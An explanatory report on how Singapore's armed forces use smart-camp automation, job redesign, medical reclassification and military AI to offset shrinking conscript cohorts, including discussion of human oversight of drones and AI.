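MINDEF's *Smart Camp Development* (2018) set out four areas of army camp operations for DSTA and the army to digitise: the weapon and equipment stores, the workshop, the cookhouse, and routine administration through an app called Camp Companion. Trials began at Stagmont Camp and Kranji Camp III, and the main six-month trial was due to end in September 2019.

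The weapon store, which the SAF calls an armskote, is the part with the most obvious potential to save manpower. Under the old system, a soldier showed his military identity card and signed for his rifle on paper. An armskote man then checked the signature against a specimen. Tham (2019), in *Smart Camp, Safety App*, described the first two steps of the replacement, and a fact sheet from MINDEF added the third:

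1. The soldier scans his identity card and his face.
2. He takes the rifle himself. A radio tag on the weapon helps the system record who has it.
3. Cameras and video analytics check which weapons are still in the store and update the count.

The last step matters because a self-service store has to detect a missing rifle without a storeman counting the racks. It was also hard to build. After the trial, DSTA and Enterprise Singapore's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) asked companies to demonstrate a prototype rack that could secure forty rifles with computer vision. A second rack, for general equipment, had to light up the correct compartment and flag anything a soldier took by mistake. The images for training the vision software had to stay off public networks. The full system had not yet gone out to tender.

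MINDEF said in 2018 that it wanted fewer people staffing the stores. It has not published how many storemen the new system has freed.

The police have been more open about their own version, which uses smart lockers, tagged weapons and facial recognition. It entered service at one neighbourhood police centre in August 2024 and had reached four by May 2025. The remaining centres should have it by December 2027, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mission Ready in Minutes* (2025). The idea is therefore workable, though a police centre differs from an army camp.

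In the smart workshop, technicians fill in electronic checklists, and the system uses their entries to generate requests for spare parts. MINDEF noted that technicians' hands tend to be greasy, so the system projects manuals onto a surface they can control without handling paper. Managers can follow each vehicle's repairs on a screen.

The army and ST Engineering opened a separate maintenance hub at Kranji in 2019. Its scanner photographs a vehicle and looks for defects in less than a minute, a job that takes a soldier 40 minutes of climbing over and under it. Scheduling software was expected to halve the number of planners. Army News (2019) put the saving in manpower costs for the hub's heavier maintenance at 20 per cent or more, a much smaller change because technicians still have to do the repairs. These figures date from the opening, so they are best read as expectations.

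The cookhouse and the Camp Companion app save soldiers time. Soldiers choose their meals a week ahead, so the cooks can prepare the right number and waste less food. Soldiers can also check how crowded the cookhouse is before they go, and collect a meal after a face or hand scan. The app records their attendance when they scan their hands at the gate. They can also use the app to book facilities, read the training programme or report a hazard.

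One soldier in the trial told Tham that writing in the books had been "much slower". The army has not published timings. In 2022, Brigadier-General David Neo, then chief of army, set a target that smart camps and similar digital tools should save one hour of every soldier's time (Teo (2022), in *Building a Stronger Army for the Future*). He did not say whether he meant an hour a day, a week or some other period, so the target cannot be converted into a number of soldiers.

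### The rollout, and two larger claims

After the trials, the army planned to install the common smart camp systems at Stagmont in 2023, at Clementi and Kranji in 2024, and at the remaining army camps from 2025. MINDEF has not published a list of the camps that have them, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition of its *Updates to Initiatives for NSFs and NSmen* mentions smart camps. The army may have kept to this schedule, but the plan is the only public evidence that it did.

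More information is available on a smaller project, the unmanned convenience stores that the supermarket group FairPrice runs in camps. Four of the 13 stores planned for ten camps and two ferry terminals were open by July 2024, including one at Clementi and one at Kranji (Mothership (2024)). The stores are convenient for soldiers because they stay open all night, and they need fewer shop staff, but they do little for the size of the fighting force.

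The projected manpower savings were much larger for Smart Base Access, a system MINDEF exhibited in May 2018. It would scan a visitor's face and phone at the gate, track him through the camp with cameras and send directions to his phone. Using data from trials, a military engineer on the project estimated that camps adopting the system could cut surveillance manpower by 60 to 80 per cent, or, at the top of that range, "from 25 men to five" (Mynewsdesk's *22 smart projects on show at inaugural Mindef/SAF digital innovation event*). MINDEF has not reported a reduction on that scale from a working camp.

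The best evidence of an army-wide benefit comes from the Smart In-Camp Training app for reservists (NSmen), which the army and DSTA were testing in 2018. It gives NSmen their training programme, packing lists and orders before they report for duty, and shows their commanders who is present, who has passed the fitness test and what training each man has done. MINDEF's *Smart In-Camp Training Application* (2018) ruled out putting classified information on the app, which is sensible for personal phones but limits it to administration.

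In July 2026 MINDEF estimated that the app, which is already in service, saves 65,176 man-days a year and had avoided about $8.3 million in costs. It did not explain how it calculated these figures. The time saved averages about a quarter of a day a year for each of the 250,000 NSmen whom the SAF can mobilise, though those who train in a given year would gain more. Even a few extra hours of training are useful to a reserve unit that meets once or twice a year, but the saving is spread too thinly across many people to fill a full-time post.

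## Can technology make up for missing conscripts?

Ng gave the most direct official answer in January 2022, when an MP asked how technology would keep the SAF ready for battle as the fertility rate fell. Ng (2022), in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, did not set out a formal argument, but his answer amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Low birth rates will make cohorts smaller.
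2. With the right machines and software, the SAF can do the same work with fewer people.
3. It can move the people this frees, along with men whom it used to exclude on medical grounds, to the jobs where it needs them.
4. Smaller cohorts will therefore not weaken Singapore's defence.

The SAF can safely expect fewer conscripts, since its intake is already falling and recent births point to smaller cohorts in the 2040s. It is harder to show that machines can make up for that many men.

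### From one crew to the whole force

Ng's best example was the TPQ-53, an army radar that tracks incoming fire to locate the weapon it came from. It needs 30 per cent fewer people than its predecessors, yet has a longer range.

Not every new system reduces the crew. PIONEER presented the Hunter, an armoured fighting vehicle with a crew of three, as an example of more combat power from less manpower. But the defence blogger David Boey (2016) listed the M113 Ultra, one of the vehicles the Hunter was due to replace, with a crew of two. Both carry eleven people in total, so on those figures the Hunter does not reduce manpower, though it may well be more effective in combat.

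Even when a crew shrinks, the force as a whole saves less manpower than the task does. The SAF's unmanned watchtowers on Jurong Island, the centre of Singapore's petrochemical industry, are an example. Troopers used to watch the sea through binoculars from eight-metre towers. The new towers have cameras that can pick out a swimmer and software that sounds a warning when something enters a restricted zone. Troopers operate them from the unit's headquarters.

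One team used to run one watch tower and can now run up to three, which would cut the tower teams by up to two-thirds. Mynewsdesk's *SAF deploys unmanned watch tower on Jurong Island* (2018) put the saving at "up to 30 per cent". Outsiders can't fully reconcile the two figures because the SAF withheld the exact staffing for security reasons. The 30 per cent probably covers more than the tower teams, for example the guards who intercept intruders, whom cameras don't replace. If cutting the tower teams by two-thirds reduced the whole guard force by 30 per cent, those teams originally made up about 45 per cent of it.

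The effect is stronger when the crew is a smaller part of the unit. Take a hypothetical unit with 600 posts, in which one crew fills 5 per cent of them, or 30. A machine cuts that crew by two-thirds, the reduction MINDEF expected from the air force's munitions loader, and so frees 20 people. For the unit as a whole, the saving is:

5% × 2/3 = 3.3%

To shrink the whole unit by a third, the SAF would need to reduce the crews that fill half the unit's posts by two-thirds. A smaller shortfall would be much easier to cover. If the intake settles at the 15,000 men a year that Ng expected in 2012, it will be about 13 per cent below the recent average, and the SAF would need to make the same two-thirds reduction in only a fifth of all posts.

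These sums leave out the work that machines add. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) told MPs that unmanned platforms still need people, though with different skills. If the machine in the example needed five extra technicians, the unit would save 2.5 per cent instead of 3.3. Technicians may also take longer to train, which matters when conscripts serve for only two years.

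Training on new equipment does not have to be long, though. The Jurong Island troopers went through the usual 11 weeks of training and then needed only two or three days to learn the new towers. The manpower a machine requires therefore depends a lot on whether its operators need to understand how it works or only how to use it.

### Using more of each cohort

The SAF is also widening the range of jobs that each conscript can do, and technology helps with this even when it does not reduce the number of posts. Men with mild asthma could not serve in the old watchtowers because they would have had to run up and down them, but they can operate the new ones from a desk. The navy has made a similar change at its base-defence operations centre, which used to accept only men fit for combat.

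The SAF redesigned 1,000 jobs in 2021 and planned to redesign another 800 by 2023, according to MINDEF's *Enhancing NS*. MINDEF reported that by February 2026 the total had reached 2,000 roles in 25 vocations, including combat medics and army technicians, and that more than 1,800 NSFs had served in roles previously closed to them. Two years earlier, MINDEF had counted 1,800 redesigned roles but only about 700 such NSFs. The number of roles is therefore a poor measure of how many people benefit. Between the two updates, roughly 550 NSFs a year moved into newly opened roles, about 3 per cent of the SAF's annual intake.

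Each conscript currently receives a Physical Employment Standard (PES), a broad medical grade that determines which training and jobs are open to him. In a larger change from October 2027, new SAF conscripts will instead receive a list of specific medical exemptions and join one of three basic training programmes. Men with no exemptions that affect training will be able to take any job. Those with some will still be able to enter support roles and certain combat roles, while those with many or serious exemptions will mostly go into service support.

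*Check-ups begin for NS pre-enlistees under refreshed medical classification system* (Devaraj, 2026) gives the example of a man with mild hearing loss. The old system grades him B2 and bars him from the standard obstacle course, which also limits his choice of jobs. Under the new system, once doctors have ruled out causes such as a brain tumour, he might skip grenade throwing but run the obstacle course and qualify for more roles.

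MINDEF expects the new system to open additional roles in the SAF, the police and the civil defence force to about 1,200 men a year, a little under 6 per cent of the three services' combined intake. The first 73 men had their check-ups in June 2026, so there are no results yet. There seems to be demand for it among conscripts, since in 2025 three out of four men who appealed against their grade before enlisting wanted a higher one.

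An MP asked in May 2026 whether the purpose was to keep combat units staffed as births decline. Chan did not answer yes or no, but said that warfare had changed and that the SAF planned its operations around "the manpower available today and in the future", so manpower is at least part of the reason.

Neither job redesign nor the new medical rules add anyone to the cohort. If a man becomes a security trooper instead of a storeman, the SAF gains only if it can do without him in the store. Smart camps could make that possible by automating the store's work. Automation does little for combat units if the storeman is medically barred from joining them, so it works much better together with job redesign. The scale is still modest, since the medical change will give a wider choice of roles to 1,200 men a year, some of them outside the SAF, while the SAF now enlists 1,800 fewer men a year than it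 did in 2016–2020.

The SAF also redeploys NSmen who have gained useful skills in civilian life. Zaqy Mohamad described a driver in a transport battalion who had become a software engineer at a government agency. In 2024 the SAF moved him to its digital command. About 850 NSmen, or about one in 300 of those the SAF can mobilise, have changed roles under this scheme since 2022, in more than twenty fields, including law and counselling. A few good software engineers can contribute a great deal, but they cannot replace the soldiers an infantry battalion needs.

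Full-time conscripts are not eligible for the scheme, because it is for skills that men acquire after their two years of service. When the SAF assigns conscripts to roles, it considers their qualifications alongside its own needs. Chan said that about half of the conscripts with nursing qualifications became medics in 2025. The other half served in other roles because of operational needs and their suitability.

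### Would a leaner force be as strong?

A smaller crew may be efficient in peacetime but too small for a war. In *Unmanned systems in the future Singapore Armed Forces SAF*, Boey pointed out that automation lets a warship sail with fewer sailors, but that someone still has to fight fires and prop up damaged compartments with timber. On the navy's landing ships, the crew fell from 130 to 65, so ten casualties would now be 15 per cent of the crew rather than 8 per cent.

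Boey acknowledged that sensors and inert gas can stop some fires before sailors have to fight them. An unmanned vessel needs no crew to fight fires, because the navy can accept losing a vessel with no one aboard. But it also has no crew to improvise. Boey gave the example of the SilkAir crash in Sumatra's Musi river in December 1997. Singapore's minehunters supported the divers, and the ships' crews adapted sensors built for open water to search the muddy river. He doubted that a small unmanned replacement could do the same.

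The objection applies to the army and air force as well. In RSIS's *Moves Aplenty as Singapore Stands on the Cusp of Demographic Shift* (2015), a researcher named Ho argued that the SAF can become only so lean, because it needs spare people to replace casualties. Singapore's best answer is its reserve, which can supply many of those people and will shrink more slowly than the active force. But reservists need time to report for duty, so they are less help in the first hours of an attack or aboard a ship already at sea.

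Automated bases are also vulnerable because they depend on networks and electricity. Zaqy Mohamad told Parliament that an attacker would try to knock out communications and power first. Chan said that cyberattacks have more ways into a country whose digital systems are tightly connected. Both men were talking about Singapore as a whole, but an air base that connects its sensors, vehicles and command post has the same problem on a smaller scale.

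The base could prepare for breakdowns by keeping people who can do the work by hand, but this would use up some of the manpower that automation was supposed to save. If a loader that needs one operator breaks down, the base needs three people again. A few trained teams could cover several tasks, since the systems are unlikely to all fail at once, although a successful attack on the network might cause that. MINDEF's savings figures do not show how many people it would keep for this purpose.

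Boey's most awkward objection for Singapore is that its neighbours can buy the same equipment. Indonesia, like Singapore, already had Leopard 2 tanks and Apache helicopters. If automation lets a small army do more, it also helps an army that has not shrunk. Technology could therefore do the work of every missing conscript and still leave Singapore weaker relative to others. Boey thought the quality of Singapore's personnel and the close integration of its forces were harder to copy. If so, the CCIS and the ability to change its software during an exercise may matter more than the drones.

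The consultant Nicholas Fang also put people first. Fang (2026), in *AI will change warfare but people remain core to SAF*, called on the SAF to improve how people and machines work together, and ministers agree. This view counts against the simplest version of the manpower argument, in which each machine replaces a certain number of soldiers and the rest of the force carries on as before. Wong reported Chan's warning that future commanders may lead smaller teams but will carry more responsibility, and will need to understand what the other services can do. It would be hard to teach conscripts all of this in their two years of service.

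### How much can one person supervise?

Some posts will remain even if the technology works perfectly, because Singapore wants people to stay in control of it. Zaqy Mohamad said in February 2026 that AI software was "about augmenting, not about replacing humans". In June, Chan told a forum that AI could help interpret information, identify targets and choose weapons faster, but people had to remain involved in every military operation. He warned against handing responsibility to an algorithm that its users do not understand, according to the Tamil-language newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026).

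How much human oversight AI needs depends on the task. Guo Jinghua, who commands the SAF unit responsible for its communications and computer systems, told Singapore Law Watch that AI agents do not need strict human oversight when they look up information or handle administration. High-risk uses need a "man-in-the-loop", a person who takes part in the decision. The SAF can therefore automate paperwork more fully than air strikes, but saving time on paperwork adds less to its fighting strength.

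Singapore has had national principles for military AI since 2021. Its submission to the United Nations lists them as responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Every system must have a well-defined use, and its developers and users are responsible for the outcome. Developers should test it to a level that suits its purpose and design it to withstand cyberattacks and attempts to fool the AI. The published principles do not limit how many machines one person may supervise or require a person to approve each strike.

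The number of machines each operator supervises matters because human attention is limited. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones and each drone flags a possible target every two minutes. The operator then has at most 12 seconds to judge each possible target. With 50 drones, the size of the swarm at Exercise Wallaby in 2025, the time falls to 2.4 seconds. An operator can probably tell a truck from a shed in 12 seconds, but is likely to need longer to work out whose truck it is or whether civilians are nearby.

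An opinion piece from Singapore Law Watch on civilian AI agents warns that people who receive hundreds of approval requests a day will eventually approve them without thinking. Operators also see mainly what the software flags. A trooper responsible for three watchtowers can dismiss a false alarm but may never notice a swimmer the software missed.

More operators would allow more careful checks, but they would use up the manpower saved. Slower checks also carry a risk. In the same speech where he promised to augment people, Zaqy Mohamad said that the time to detect a threat, decide and act was shrinking to seconds, and that the SAF risked being outpaced without AI.

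One option is to supervise at a higher level. A commander could decide in advance where a swarm may fly and what it may look for, let it navigate by itself, and still require human approval for each strike. One person could then reasonably direct many surveillance drones, though not approve many strikes at once. This approach relies heavily on testing, because nobody checks each small decision as it happens. DSTA is working with industry and researchers on ways to test autonomous systems, according to GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*. Testing takes skilled engineers, so it will use some of the manpower that a swarm saves in the field.
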